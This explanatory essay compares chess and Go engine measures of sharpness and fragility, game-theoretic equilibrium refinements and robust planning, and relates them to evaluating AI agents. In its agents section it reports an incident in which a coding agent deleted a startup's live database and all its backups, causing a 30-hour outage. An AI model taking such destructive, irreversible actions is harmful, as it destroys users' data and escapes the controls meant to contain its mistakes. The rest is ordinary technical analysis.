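# Equal scores, unequal fragility: what chess and Go engine analysis shows, and what carries over to AI agents

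## What it means for two choices to score the same and differ in fragility

In the study of games and AI agents, a choice's fragility is how much its expected result falls when later play contains errors or something in the surroundings goes wrong. The usual scores don't measure this. A chess program rates a position with a single number, and a benchmark rates an AI agent by the share of test tasks it completes. Two positions or two agents can have the same score and still fare very differently after a mistake. Chess players call a position sharp when small mistakes in it have serious consequences, and researchers in chess and Go have tried to measure sharpness. People who test AI agents have similarly found that agents that do well on a benchmark may not work reliably in use.

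*Win-Draw-Loss evaluation*, an article from LCZero, the project that develops the chess program Leela Chess Zero, compares two drawn games from the final of the seventeenth Top Chess Engine Championship. In game 53, Leela's opponent, the program Stockfish, displayed a score of 0.0, meaning a level position, on every move from the 22nd onward. Leela put the probability of a draw below one half until move 50 and gave both sides solid chances to win. In game 71, Leela's estimate pointed to a dead draw from early on.

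A position can be level because neither side has any chance of winning, or because both sides do. *Evaluating Sharpness using LC0's WDL*, by the chess blogger ChessEngineLab, makes this distinction and compares two positions that Stockfish scores at about −0.5, slightly worse for White. In one, from a 2021 game between Fabiano Caruana and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave, White is down a piece and three pawns, but Black can hardly get any pieces out. On a sharpness score computed from the probabilities of a win, draw and loss, that position gets 1.8 and the other, calmer position gets 0.14.

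### Engines, evaluations and tablebases

A chess engine is a program that chooses moves by a search called minimax. It tries each of its own moves, then each reply, then each answer to that reply, down to some depth. It gives each final position a rough score and passes the scores back up, assuming that each side always takes its best move. A full search soon becomes impossible, so engines skip most of the branches. According to the Stockfish developers' FAQ, version 15.1 at a depth of 50 half-moves follows about 1.5 moves per half-move on average, so it misses some short checkmates that an exhaustive search would find.

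Chess engines score a position with a number called the evaluation, stated in pawns or centipawns (hundredths of a pawn). It began as a count of material. Stockfish now ties the scale to results, so that +1.0 means a 50 per cent chance of winning, and 0.0 means equal chances of winning and losing, with a draw nearly certain. Those odds come from games Stockfish played against itself at a fixed time limit. Against a weak opponent, a player with a negative evaluation can still win.

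The scale also changes over time. On 1 September 2026 the developers refitted it to about two million recent games, and a score previously shown as 78 centipawns now appears as roughly 100. The change affected the display but not the engine's play, according to the commit message in NextChessMove's *Dev Builds » 20260901-1504* (2026). The same fit gives a draw rate of 98.7 per cent for a position scored 0.0 with most of the pieces still on the board.

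Many engines can also print a win–draw–loss estimate (WDL), which gives three probabilities instead of one number. LCZero gives a sample line of output in which an evaluation of 33 centipawns comes with a 39.5 per cent chance of a win, 32.4 of a draw and 28.1 of a loss. Until July 2019 Leela combined the three by counting a draw as half a win, which in the sample would give 0.395 + 0.162 = 0.557. A certain draw and an even chance of winning or losing both score 0.5 by this method, so the combined score doesn't show how they differ in fragility.

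A WDL estimate still describes games between particular kinds of players, usually the engine and a copy of itself. *Engine-Equal, Human-Unequal* (Park, 2026) argues that human results are a separate matter. It also notes that the same centipawn value corresponds to different win, draw and loss odds depending on how much material is left, so that value alone is incomplete even for engines.

For positions with few pieces, a tablebase replaces estimates with a complete table of exact results. It gives each position's minimax value, which is the result if both sides play perfectly from there. Its makers work backwards from the checkmates and label every position from which one side can force a win; the remaining positions are draws. In 2018, revoof's *7-piece Syzygy tablebases are complete* announced the first free table for all seven-piece positions, which covers about 424 trillion positions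 in 18.4 terabytes. *Op1*, from the chess site Lichess, describes the site's addition of a partial eight-piece table, which holds only 1.3 per cent of the legal eight-piece positions but about half of those that occur in real games. Nobody has a table for the starting position, which has 32 pieces.

Knowing a position's result under perfect play does not tell you how easy that result is to reach. In the ninth game of the 1984 world championship match between Anatoly Karpov and Garry Kasparov, Black reached a position with a single drawing move (an "only move"), a bishop retreat to the corner of the board. Analysts needed about thirty years to establish that no other move drew, and the new table confirms it. A tablebase labels that position a "draw", the same label it gives to an ending with just two kings. Players also fail to win won positions. Lichess lists a 2023 game between Michael Adams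 and Hannes Stefansson in which White had a forced win according to the tables, but the players drew.

### Agents and success rates

According to the OECD's *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is*, an AI agent perceives and acts on its environment with a degree of autonomy and uses tools to reach goals. In a language-model agent, a model such as Claude or GPT writes each action as text, for example a command, a search query, or a call to another program. The surrounding software, called the scaffold, carries out the action and returns the result, and then the model chooses the next action. This cycle may repeat many times.

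Engines and agents are both policies. A policy is any rule, program or model that chooses an action in every situation. A rollout is one run of a policy from a given state to the end.

A benchmark turns an agent's rollouts into a number. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* describes the usual setup, in which a task has fixed inputs and success criteria, and each attempt at it is a trial. A grader checks each trial, often by looking at the state the agent has left behind. If a booking agent says it has booked a flight, for example, the grader checks the database for the reservation. The success rate is the share of trials that pass, so it depends on what the grader counts as success. Claude Opus 4.5 once failed a flight-booking task because it found a loophole in the airline's policy that the test's designers had not foreseen, even though the customer would have been better off.

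Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* that an average of this kind can cover different patterns of failure. Suppose two agents each succeed half the time. One passes the same half of the tasks on every attempt, while the other has an independent 50% chance of passing any task on each attempt. If both attempt every task three times, the first passes all three attempts on half of the tasks, but the second does so on only about one in eight. The average also doesn't measure how serious a failure is, so a badly formatted answer and a folder of deleted files each count as one failed trial.

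### Fragility and its error model

The fragility of a choice can be measured as its expected result under undisturbed conditions minus its expected result under a stated set of errors or disturbances. This set, called the error model, specifies who errs, how often and in what way, and fragility can't be calculated without it.

How much depends on the "who" is easy to see from a little arithmetic. Count a win as 1, a draw as ½ and a loss as 0. Say that White can steer either into a dead draw or into a sharp line where first White and then Black must find one difficult move, and whoever misses it loses. With perfect play both choices are worth 0.5, and the dead draw stays at 0.5 whoever errs. The sharp line does not:

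| Who misses the difficult move one time in five | White's expected result in the sharp line | Fragility for White |
|---|---|---|
| White only | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Black only | 0.60 | −0.10 |
| Both | 0.48 | 0.02 |

So on the same board and at the same error rate, the sharp line can be a bad choice, a good one or a nearly neutral one, depending on which side errs. When both sides err, the losses and gains almost cancel on average, but far fewer games end in draws. Anyone who looks only at the average result when both sides err equally will therefore miss most of what players mean by sharpness.

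In *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection*, Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2016) use a clear, checkable definition of a blunder: a move that worsens the minimax value for the player who makes it. They note that of two drawing moves, which have the same minimax value, one may leave the opponent with a much harder task and so win more often in practice. Playing the other could then count as a milder kind of mistake. Deliberately giving the opponent the harder problem is called speculative play, which they leave aside in favour of the strict definition.

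A position's fragility depends on how players err as well as on how many errors are available. In a position with thirty legal moves, only one of which draws, a player who picks moves at random holds the draw one time in thirty. A person may find that move at once if it is the only way to recapture a piece, an example Anderson and colleagues also use. Random moves are easy to compute with, but they are a poor model of human error.

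An agent's tools and environment can malfunction, a problem that barely arises in chess. Rabanser and colleagues separate the ordinary variation between repeated runs from the effects of three kinds of perturbation, which are controlled changes that leave the task solvable. Tools may time out or return errors, the environment may change in ways that should not matter, such as the order of the fields in a data record, or the user may word the same request differently. For each kind, they divide the success rate under perturbation by the undisturbed success rate and cap the ratio at 1. An agent that falls from 80 to 60 per cent gets 0.75, whereas subtraction gives a fragility of 20 points. If two agents start from the same undisturbed rate, the ratio and the subtraction rank them alike, except that the cap hides any improvement. The scheme leaves out deliberate attacks, which need a different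 error model because an adversary looks for the weakest spot and the faults no longer occur by chance.

Chess research also uses "fragility" for a different quantity, one that involves no error model. Barthelemy (2024), in *Fragility of Chess positions*, draws a network of which pieces attack and defend which, and adds up how central the attacked pieces are. This sum measures tension on the board at one moment, which may well correlate with serious mistakes.

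### Equal by which yardstick, and equal what?

"Equal" can also mean several things. Two choices may have the same minimax value, the same engine evaluation or the same measured success rate. A tie on one of these measures doesn't guarantee a tie on another, so tied choices are equivalent only on the measure used.

Minimax value is exact but very coarse. Chess has only three values, so very different positions share each one. An engine evaluation is finer and is available throughout the game, but it varies with the engine, the version and the search depth, and one of two moves evaluated at 0.0 may lose by force. A measured success rate comes from a finite number of trials. An agent that passes 80 of 100 independent trials has a margin of error of about eight percentage points in either direction, so the true success rates of two agents that each pass 80 could easily differ by several points.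 Equal evaluations and equal success rates are therefore weaker evidence that two choices are equally good than equal minimax values are. If two choices match on either of these measures but differ in fragility, part of that difference could be a difference in quality that the measure was too imprecise to detect.

In chess, a move leads to exactly one position, so comparing two moves means comparing the positions that follow. Minimax values and evaluations apply to individual positions and moves, whereas a success rate applies to a whole policy over a whole set of tasks and doesn't evaluate any single choice the agent made. To compare two of an agent's actions by success rate, a tester would have to return to the same state, force each action in turn, and let some policy finish many rollouts after each.

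An action's fragility depends on both the action and the policy that continues from it. The sharp line above is safe for a player who never misses the difficult move.

### An invented example: changing a live database

In a hypothetical example, an agent has to change how an online shop's database stores customers' addresses while the shop is open. It can edit the live database directly with a few commands. Or it can copy the database, edit and check the copy, and then switch the shop over to it, leaving the old database in place.

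In a clean test, where the tools work and the agent makes no mistakes, both plans end with the addresses stored correctly. A grader that inspects the final state passes both every time, so the plans are outcome-equivalent by measured success.

If the agent gets one command wrong and wipes a column of addresses, the shop loses the column under the direct plan, and how bad that is depends on the backups. Under the copy plan, the check reveals the damage, and the agent discards the copy and starts again.

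Engineers work in the second way when they use a blue/green deployment. *Using Amazon RDS Blue/Green Deployments for database updates* describes the version sold by AWS, Amazon's cloud business. Engineers change and test a synchronised copy of the live system, then switch over to it, usually in under a minute, and the old live system is kept afterwards. In *Fully managed Blue/Green Deployment in Amazon Aurora PostgreSQL*, AWS warns that changing the live system directly is not necessarily safe even after extensive testing, but concedes that setting up a blue/green deployment by hand is not straightforward.

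The extra steps introduce new ways to fail. Edits to the copy can conflict with updates arriving from the live database, and the copy can fall behind under heavy traffic. The copy plan is less fragile if the error model contains only mistaken commands, but the direct plan is less fragile if the model contains only synchronisation faults, because that plan never synchronises anything.

An agent's surroundings can also remove the protection. In April 2026 a coding agent, the tool Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the live database and all the backups of PocketOS, a rental-management platform, in nine seconds. The outage lasted 30 hours, according to the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026). The mistake should have stayed inside a staging environment, a separate area like the one the copy plan uses. Jer Crane of PocketOS blamed the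 set-up more than the model, according to TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* (2026). The agent had access tokens that worked across environments, the hosting company's interface let one call erase a storage volume without confirmation, and the backups were on the same volume as the live data.

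## Theory: why the best achievable value cannot rank tied choices

In a clean test, the two database plans tie because nothing goes wrong after the agent chooses. Likewise, two drawing moves tie in a tablebase because minimax assumes perfect play after either move. Every move that reaches the best value is optimal, and the calculation has no further step for ranking the optimal moves.

The Nash equilibrium is a more general idea that also covers games with hidden information, such as poker. A strategy tells a player what to do at every point in the game. Two strategies form a Nash equilibrium if neither player can do better by changing only their own strategy. In a two-player zero-sum game, where one player's gain is the other's loss, every equilibrium strategy guarantees its player the value of the game, so equilibrium strategies also tie.

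Strategies with the same best achievable value can do very differently against someone who errs. *Equilibrium Refinement for the Age of Machines* (Farina and Sandholm, 2021) gives a small example. One player can stop the game and collect 1 from the opponent, or can make the mistake of continuing, which lets the opponent choose between a payoff of 0 and a payoff of 5. A rational player always stops, so the opponent's plan for the other branch doesn't affect the result. A strategy that chooses 0 there can therefore be part of a Nash equilibrium, even though it gives up 5 points against a player who continues.

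In chess, this defect is easy to repair by requiring best play in every position, including those that only a mistake can lead to. Game theorists call this subgame perfection, and anyone who always follows a tablebase satisfies it. But subgame perfection doesn't rank two drawing moves either, because the value of each move still assumes best play afterward.

### Two drawing moves and a slip rate

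Suppose White has two drawing moves. One leads to a long defence in which White must find four only moves (moves that alone hold the draw), and the other to a short defence with one. Assume that White slips 5 per cent of the time at each only move, slips are independent, any slip loses, and Black never errs. White then holds the long defence with probability 0.95⁴ ≈ 0.81 and the short one with probability 0.95. With a draw counted as ½, the expected results are about 0.41 and 0.475. Both moves are worth 0.5 under perfect play, so their fragilities are about 0.09 and 0.025.

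For a slip rate ε and k only moves, the chance of losing is

1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ = kε − ½k(k − 1)ε² + …

When ε is small, the first term dominates, so the chance of losing is roughly the number of critical decisions times the slip rate. For the long defence, this approximation gives 20 per cent, compared with an exact figure of 18.5 per cent. It overstates the risk because White can lose the game only once.

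As the slip rate approaches zero, the chance of holding approaches 1 in both defences, but the ratio of their chances of losing approaches four to one. The short defence is better at any positive slip rate, and the two are equal only when White never slips.

All this treats the only moves as equally hard. If they aren't, the chance of losing is about the sum of the separate slip rates. Four obvious recaptures that White misses one time in 200 add up to about 2 per cent, which is safer than one difficult move missed 5 per cent of the time. Some slips also cost less than the whole half point, and Black can slip too. To a first approximation,

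expected result ≈ minimax value − sum of (White's slip rate × its cost) + sum of (Black's slip rate × White's gain),

where the sums run over the decisions that come up if both sides otherwise play their best moves. A tablebase supplies the first term, and the costs and gains as well. It contains no slip rates.

### Whose errors count

In 1975 the economist Reinhard Selten built mistakes into the definition of equilibrium. His method requires players to give every available action at least some small probability ε, finds a Nash equilibrium of this perturbed game, and then lets ε shrink to zero. The strategies that these equilibria approach are called trembling-hand perfect. If the minimum applies separately at each decision point, they form an extensive-form perfect equilibrium (the "extensive form" is the game written out as a tree). *Last-Iterate Convergence to Trembling-Hand Perfect Equilibria*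 (Bernasconi, Marchesi and Trovò, 2022) explains that a player in such an equilibrium allows for future mistakes by both sides, including their own.

With one common slip rate, this method picks the short defence. The short defence holds more often in every perturbed game, so White plays the long defence only as often as the forced minimum requires, and never in the limit. *Observable Perfect Equilibrium* (Ganzfried, 2022) notes that the general definition lets the minimums differ between actions and shrink at different speeds. If White's slips in the long defence shrink like ε² and those in the short defence like ε, the long defence loses with probability about 4ε² and becomes the safer one. Both moves are therefore extensive-form perfect under the general definition. The extra assumption that slips are about equally likely in both defences singles out the short one.

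In a quasi-perfect equilibrium, which Eric van Damme introduced in 1984, each player allows for the opponent's slips but assumes that their own later play will be faultless. *Quasi-Perfect Stackelberg Equilibrium* (Marchesi, Farina and colleagues, 2018) treats this assumption as reasonable. But it makes the concept useless for choosing between the two defences, because with faultless play White draws either way. White may therefore pick either one or choose at random.

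Farina and Sandholm's own concept, the one-sided quasi-perfect equilibrium, goes further by assuming that only one player makes mistakes. The other player, the "machine", has no reason to prefer the short defence either.

Quasi-perfection can separate moves that set the opponent different problems. In the earlier example, White chooses between a dead draw and a sharp line with one difficult move for each side. If both players slip at rate ε, White can expect ½(1 − ε²) from the sharp line, slightly less than the ½ from the dead draw. White therefore chooses the dead draw under extensive-form perfection with a common slip rate. Under quasi-perfection, White ignores their own possible slips, expects ½(1 + ε) from the sharp line, and chooses it instead.

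| Concept | Errors White counts | Long or short defence | Dead draw or sharp line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimax value, Nash equilibrium | None | Tied | Tied |
| Extensive-form perfect, common slip rate | Both players' | Short defence | Dead draw |
| Quasi-perfect | Black's | Tied | Sharp line |
| One-sided quasi-perfect, White as the machine | Black's | Tied | Sharp line |

Many theorists prefer quasi-perfection, mainly because it never recommends a weakly dominated strategy, while extensive-form perfection sometimes does. Declining the sharp line is weakly dominated here because, if White plays it correctly, the sharp line never turns out worse than the dead draw and sometimes turns out better. Farina and Sandholm quote the game theorist Jean-François Mertens, who thought the quasi-perfect concept "in fact far superior".

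That is a good argument for a player who can rely on their own later moves. But a person at the board may make mistakes later, as may an agent that sometimes sends a wrong command. A measure of fragility has to include the player's own slips, so extensive-form perfection is the closer match, despite its faults.

Roger Myerson's proper equilibrium, a further refinement, adds the assumption that players make worse mistakes less often. If one option is worse than another, a player chooses it at most ε times as often. The options can be complete plans or single actions at one decision point, and Ganzfried (2026), in *Polynomial-Time Computation of Extensive-Form Proper Equilibria in Two-Player Zero-Sum Games*, gives an example where these two versions allow different choices. A player can take one point at once or go on to another decision, where the right choice also gives one point and the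 wrong choice gives nothing. When the definition compares single actions, it takes into account that the player might make a mistake later, so the player must take the point at once. When it compares complete plans, "go on, then choose correctly" also earns one point, so the player may go on.

This example compares one critical decision with none, so any positive slip rate gives the same answer. With four critical decisions against one, the answer depends on the slip rates. Even the version that compares single actions allows White's slips to be far rarer in the long defence than in the short one, and then White may choose the long defence. The theory doesn't contain slip rates, so they have to come from elsewhere.

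A seemingly harmless error model can also lead to bad moves. Farina and Sandholm considered a rule that gives every *sequence* of a player's actions, instead of every single action, the same minimum probability. In one small game, the resulting equilibrium has a player who has already erred choose with equal probability between a good move and a clearly worse one, because the minimums use up all the probability available on that branch. Ganzfried argued in 2022 that the usual refinements assume too many errors, since seeing an opponent make one irrational bet gives a player no reason to expect mistakes everywhere. His observable perfect equilibrium accounts only for the mistakes the player has seen the opponent make, and otherwise treats the opponent as rational. In a simplified poker game, it selects a single equilibrium, while the earlier refinements for game trees leave a range of them.

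### What researchers can compute

For two-player zero-sum games, all these equilibria can be found in polynomial time, meaning that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the game tree. Algorithms for proper equilibria, which come in two versions, took longest to find. The version over complete plans has had a polynomial-time algorithm since 2008. For the version that compares single actions, and so takes a player's own later slips into account, Ganzfried gave the first such algorithm in 2026, though he doesn't claim that it is efficient in practice. *The Complexity of Proper Equilibrium in Extensive-Form and Polytope Games* (Zhang, Anagnostides and colleagues, 2026) looks beyond zero-sum games and settles a question that had been open for almost two decades. It proves that finding a proper equilibrium over complete plans is exactly as hard as finding a Nash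 equilibrium in games that can be written out as a tree, and that it is NP-hard in a broader class called polytope games.

The practical results are more modest. Farina and Sandholm timed three of the refinements on small card and dice games and on one poker endgame with about 21.6 million possible endings. They computed the one-sided equilibrium four to five times faster than the quasi-perfect one, which usually took half as long as the extensive-form perfect one. On the poker endgame, the one-sided computation took 10 to 20 minutes per player. The quasi-perfect computation failed for one of the two players and the extensive-form perfect one failed for both, because the small probabilities made the arithmetic unstable. Against imperfect programs, the refined strategies tended to earn more than ordinary equilibrium strategies. Bernasconi and colleagues later designed a method that passes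 through the game tree repeatedly and provably approaches an extensive-form perfect equilibrium, without solving the large optimisation problems that limit the other algorithms.

None of this comes close to handling the full game of chess. But chess doesn't need most of this machinery, because the players can see the whole position. In a small endgame, if we knew the slip rate for every decision, we could work backward from the final positions, much as tablebase makers do, but average over the slips instead of always taking the best move.

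People who compute equilibria often judge a strategy by its exploitability. This is the value of the game minus the strategy's expected result against the opponent best suited to beat it. Bernasconi and colleagues use a related quantity, the Nash gap, which for a pair of strategies adds up both players' exploitabilities:

gap = (best result anyone could get against the second player's strategy) − (worst result the first player's strategy could suffer).

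Every equilibrium strategy has an exploitability of zero, so exploitability can't rank them. To see whether their method handled mistakes better, Bernasconi and colleagues had to measure how much players lose on average over all decision points, including those that equilibrium play never reaches.

Exploitability does rank players who slip. If White slips 5 per cent of the time, its exploitability is 0.09 when it chooses the long defence and 0.025 when it chooses the short one. These values match the fragilities calculated earlier, which also assumed an opponent who never errs.

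### One decision-maker and an uncertain world

Most agents have no opponent, but their surroundings may not behave as expected. The standard model is the Markov decision process, in which an action leads to each possible next state with a known probability and the agent collects rewards as it goes. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) points out a gap similar to the one in Nash equilibrium, which is that a policy that is optimal from a given starting state may choose badly in states it never visits.

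In a robust Markov decision process, the designer doesn't know the probabilities exactly and specifies a set of possible ones. The usual aim is to find the policy with the best worst case. If White's slip rate at each only move can be anything from 0 to 10 per cent, White's worst-case chance of making no slip is 0.9⁴ = 0.66 in the long defence and 0.9 in the short one, so the robust choice is the short one. The range of slip rates is itself an error model, and it is enough to rank the two defences.

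Choices can also tie on their worst-case value. *Best-Effort Policies for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Abate, Badings and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which an agent earns nothing in one state and 1 per step in another. From the poor state, the first action reaches the rich state with probability ξ and the second with probability 2ξ, where ξ can be anything from 0 to 0.5. In the worst case ξ is 0, so the agent never leaves the poor state and every policy earns nothing. At every other value of ξ, the second action is better. With ξ at 0.5 and rewards discounted by 10 per cent per step, an agent that always takes the second action earns about 6.2 in total, compared with 4.5 for one that always takes the first.

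Abate and colleagues break such ties with a best-effort rule. Among the policies with the best worst case, they keep those that no other policy dominates. One policy dominates another if it does at least as well under every probability in the set and better under at least one. They prove that an undominated policy always exists among those with the best worst case, and they find it with little extra computation. They also argue that worst-case reasoning alone is often too pessimistic, since the wind a drone meets, for example, isn't chosen to produce the worst outcome. The rule works without an estimate of how likely each probability is, so it can't rank two policies that are each better under different conditions. Many real choices between fragile and robust plans are of this kind.

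Two papers from the 1990s, both put online in 2013, start instead from definite probabilities of failure. *Robust Planning in Uncertain Environments* (Pimentel and Brem, 2013) defines robustness as a plan's capacity for "graceful degradation", or how well it does when some of its actions fail. In its simulations, a robot arm stacks blocks, and picking up or stacking a block fails 28 per cent of the time. The user sets a robustness factor that makes the planner more averse to risk. Over 10,000 simulated runs of each plan, a bolder plan averaged 32.06 and a more cautious one 31.50, but the bolder plan's scores varied more, with a standard deviation of 9.67 compared with 6.82. If every action succeeds, the bolder plan scores 51 and the cautious one 43.

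By this report's definition, the bold plan is much more fragile, since failures lower its score by about 19 points on average, compared with about 11.5 for the cautious plan. But the bold plan has the higher average score, so it is still the better choice for anyone who wants the highest expected score. The cautious plan is preferable only for someone who minds low scores disproportionately.

### When fragility adds nothing

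Chávez and Shachter (2013), in *Decision Flexibility*, turn this point into a general theorem. They define an action's brittleness as its average shortfall from the action that would have been best in hindsight:

brittleness of action d = E[best value in hindsight − value of d]

The average best value in hindsight is the same whichever action one takes, so the action with the smallest shortfall always has the highest expected value. Decision theorists call this the action of maximal expected utility. If the probabilities are correct, it is already the least brittle action.

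They then describe a case where the two seem to come apart. Someone has to choose where to hold a party and thinks the chance of sun is 80 per cent. The payoffs are in dollars:

| Place | Sun | Rain | Expected value, 80% sun | Brittleness, 80% sun | Expected value, uniform belief | Brittleness, uniform belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outdoors | 100 | 0 | 80 | 10 | 50 | 25 |
| Porch | 90 | 20 | 76 | 14 | 55 | 20 |
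| Indoors | 40 | 50 | 42 | 48 | 45 | 30 |

Outdoors has the highest expected value, but Chávez and Shachter find the porch the most flexible choice because they replace the host's 80 per cent with a uniform belief, which treats every chance of sun from 0 to 100 per cent as equally likely. Under that belief the porch also has the highest expected value, so the theorem holds in both halves of the table. The "flexible" choice is the best choice for someone with a different forecast. The exercise does show how wrong the forecast has to be to change the best choice, since the porch overtakes outdoors once the chance of sun drops below two thirds.

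Even the value of keeping one's options open needs no separate measure, as long as the ordinary calculation includes later decisions. In a variant where the chance of sun is 70 per cent, a host who starts on the porch can pay for a reliable forecast on the day and move the party. That plan is worth about $73 after costs, compared with $70 for committing to the garden.

Chávez and Shachter accept the objection that nobody has the correct probabilities. They hope that a plan's response to the uncertainties a decision-maker has spelled out gives some clue to its response to those nobody thought of, but their paper doesn't test this.

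The theorem implies that a measure of fragility can improve the choice between two tied options only if the tied values rest on the wrong error model or leave out something that matters, such as how bad the failures are. In chess, the error model is wrong for human players, because a minimax value assumes no errors and an engine's evaluation reflects the engine's own errors. A sharpness measure could therefore help by serving as a proxy for the human errors these values omit. The proper test is whether it predicts human results better than the evaluation alone.

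Unlike the best achievable value, an agent's success rate already includes the agent's own slips, at the rate it makes them in the test. If two agents each have a true success rate of 80 per cent and their real work matches the test, they will succeed equally often, even if they fail in different ways. Measuring fragility can distinguish them only when conditions change or some failures do more damage than others. A test of the two database plans that included mistaken commands at their real rate and graded the damage would have ranked the plans without a separate measure of fragility.

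## Sharpness and complexity measures computed from engine analysis

A move's fragility depends on how often players make mistakes later and how much those mistakes worsen their position. A chess engine can estimate how much a mistake worsens the position, because it can list the best few moves with an evaluation for each. These evaluations and the engine's win–draw–loss estimates change as the search goes deeper. Researchers and chess programmers have combined this output into several measures of sharpness and complexity. None of the measures includes an observed mistake rate, so most use a proxy for it, and the measures often differ on which positions are dangerous.

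### The gap and the spread

The gap is the evaluation of the best move minus that of the second-best, both from the viewpoint of the player to move:

Δ = E₁ − E₂

If the best move keeps the game level at 0.00 and the next best leads to −3.00, the gap between them is 300 centipawns, and the best move is in practice an only move. If the two best moves lead to 0.00, the gap is zero, however bad the other moves are.

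The spread takes in more of the list. Park, who recorded the four best moves in each of 1,661 positions that Stockfish scores as level, includes a spread over these four among six sharpness measures. A simple version subtracts the fourth-best evaluation from the best. In three invented level positions it gives:

| Evaluations of the four best moves (centipawns) | Gap | Best minus fourth |
|---|---|---|
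| 0, −300, −310, −320 | 300 | 320 |
| 0, 0, −300, −310 | 0 | 310 |
| 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |

The gap doesn't distinguish a position where only two of the four moves hold from one where all four do. The spread separates these two cases, but it hardly distinguishes a position with one saving move from a position with two.

A gap of 300 centipawns matters much more in a level position than in a won one, because a player who falls from +9 to +6 normally still wins. Guid and Bratko's *Computer Analysis of Chess Champions* therefore excludes moves when the best move and the move played are both evaluated at more than two pawns in either side's favor. Biswas and Regan's *Quantifying Depth and Complexity of Thinking and Knowledge* instead scales down differences between evaluations far from zero, by integrating 1/(1 + |x|) between the two evaluations. A drop from 1 pawn to 0 then counts as 0.69, and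 a drop from 6 pawns to 5 counts as 0.15.

The gap estimates how much a player loses by missing the best move. A larger gap makes a miss more serious, but the best move also tends to be easier to find. Guid and Bratko found that world champions played the best move more often when the gap was larger. Barthelemy (2025), in *Not all Chess960 positions are equally complex*, looked at thinking times for about 3,300 moves from 1,000 online blitz games by strong players. The players thought longest when the gap was around 10 centipawns and moved faster as it grew.

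Averages hide the worst cases. An obvious recapture and a hidden defensive move can both have a gap of 300 centipawns over the next-best move. A player can use a large gap only if they can see it during the game.

### The entropy of a principal variation

Barthelemy (2025), in *Chess variation entropy and engine relevance for humans*, turns the gap into a slip rate. He assumes that the player chooses between the two best moves and finds the better one with probability

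p = 1 / (1 + e^(−Δ/Δ₀))

The skill parameter Δ₀ is roughly the smallest difference in evaluation the player can notice. When the gap equals Δ₀, the player finds the best move 73 per cent of the time. Barthelemy sets Δ₀ at 10 centipawns for experts, 50 for intermediate players and 100 for beginners. With a gap of 300 centipawns, a beginner in this model misses the best move 4.7 per cent of the time, close to the 5 per cent slip rate assumed earlier for the two drawing defences. With a gap of zero, even an expert picks the engine's first choice only half the time.

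He then follows the principal variation, the sequence of best moves that the engine expects, for n half-moves and multiplies the probabilities. The measure is the negative logarithm of the product:

S = −log₂(p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ) = Σ log₂(1 + e^(−Δᵢ/Δ₀))

S is measured in bits. It is close to 0 when the best move stands out clearly at every step and equals n when the two best moves tie at every step. It counts both players' moves because anyone calculating a line must also foresee the replies. Barthelemy uses eight half-moves and treats more than 4 bits, equivalent to 16 equally likely outcomes, as a heavy mental load.

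He calculated S for about 9,500 positions from 100 games at the 2023 World Rapid Championship. With the beginner setting, S averaged between 6 and 7 bits throughout the game. With the expert setting, it started near 4 bits, fell, and rose again in long endgames. However, these games were between leading players, not beginners. The beginner setting was bound to give the highest entropy because it uses a larger Δ₀, which produces a larger S for any fixed set of gaps.

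With the expert setting, lines above 4 bits are most common when the evaluation is close to zero, and about 64 per cent of positions were within one pawn of level. Barthelemy concludes that experts find level positions particularly challenging, probably because these offer more viable moves. But having many viable moves also makes a position forgiving, so the peak near zero could instead mean that experts are safest there.

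### The same measure for starting positions

In Chess960, the pieces on the back rank start in one of 960 arrangements, so players can't rely on memorised openings. Barthelemy's Chess960 paper adds up the same logarithms over the first ten moves by each side, with Δ₀ at 10 centipawns, and keeps the totals for White and Black apart:

total complexity = S_W + S_B; asymmetry = S_B − S_W

For the ordinary starting position, S_W is 5.42 bits and S_B is 5.79, for a total of 11.2 and an asymmetry of about +0.4. By this measure, Black has slightly harder decisions. Across all 960 starting positions, the asymmetry ranges from −4.4 to +4.2 bits and correlates only weakly (about 0.15) with the engine's evaluation. Two positions with the same evaluation can therefore differ greatly in which side has the harder decisions and by how much.

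Barthelemy also points out that S uses only the probability of the best move, so it isn't an entropy in the usual sense, which would average over all the possible moves. For a beginner choosing between two moves 300 centipawns apart, the true entropy is 0.28 bits, but the term in S is 0.07 bits. When the two moves have equal scores, both measures equal 1 bit.

The rankings changed between versions of the paper. A December 2025 version, which used depth-14 searches and averaged five games per position, put ordinary chess at the 47th percentile for complexity and ranked position 226 as the most complex. A later version, which used depth-15 searches and a revised procedure, puts ordinary chess at about the 72nd percentile and ranks position 524 as the most complex. Barthelemy warns that deeper searches may change the order again. The broad finding that the positions differ may well hold, but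 the score of any single position is unreliable.

As evidence that S reflects difficulty, he reports that thinking time rises with S across 70,150 moves from online games. In that test he set Δ₀ according to each player's rating, so part of the rise could come from differences between weaker and stronger players. Thinking time is also an indirect sign of danger, because a player can spend five minutes choosing between two equally good moves when neither would be a mistake.

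### Two opposite readings of entropy

Suppose a beginner has to follow an eight-half-move line in which every gap is 300 centipawns, and another in which every gap is zero. Barthelemy's model gives:

| | Every gap 300 | Every gap 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of the best move at each decision | 95.3% | 50% |
| Chance that all eight moves match the line | 68% | 0.4% |
| S for the line | 0.56 bits | 8 bits |
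| Entropy of each choice between the two best moves | 0.28 bits | 1 bit |
| Average loss at each decision | 14 centipawns | 0 |

Under Barthelemy's interpretation, the line with zero gaps is as hard as a line can be, but a player who chooses the second-best move there loses nothing. Park interprets entropy the opposite way in one measure, treating low entropy over the candidate moves as a sign of sharpness because one move then accounts for nearly all the value. Guid and Bratko likewise argue that making a good decision shouldn't be difficult when several choices are equally good.

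The readings disagree because they count different things as failure. S is based on the chance of reproducing the engine's exact line, which equals the chance of holding the game only if every departure loses. The earlier example of a long defence with four only moves and a short one with a single only move meets this condition. If each only move has a gap of 300 and we count only White's decisions, the beginner's S is 0.28 bits for the long defence and 0.07 for the short one, and the chances of holding are 82 and 95 per cent, so S ranks the two defences correctly.

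Adding four harmless decisions to the short defence, each with two equally good moves, raises its S to 4.07 bits, far above the long defence's 0.28, although White still holds it 95 per cent of the time. A player who chose the move with the lower S would now choose the riskier defence.

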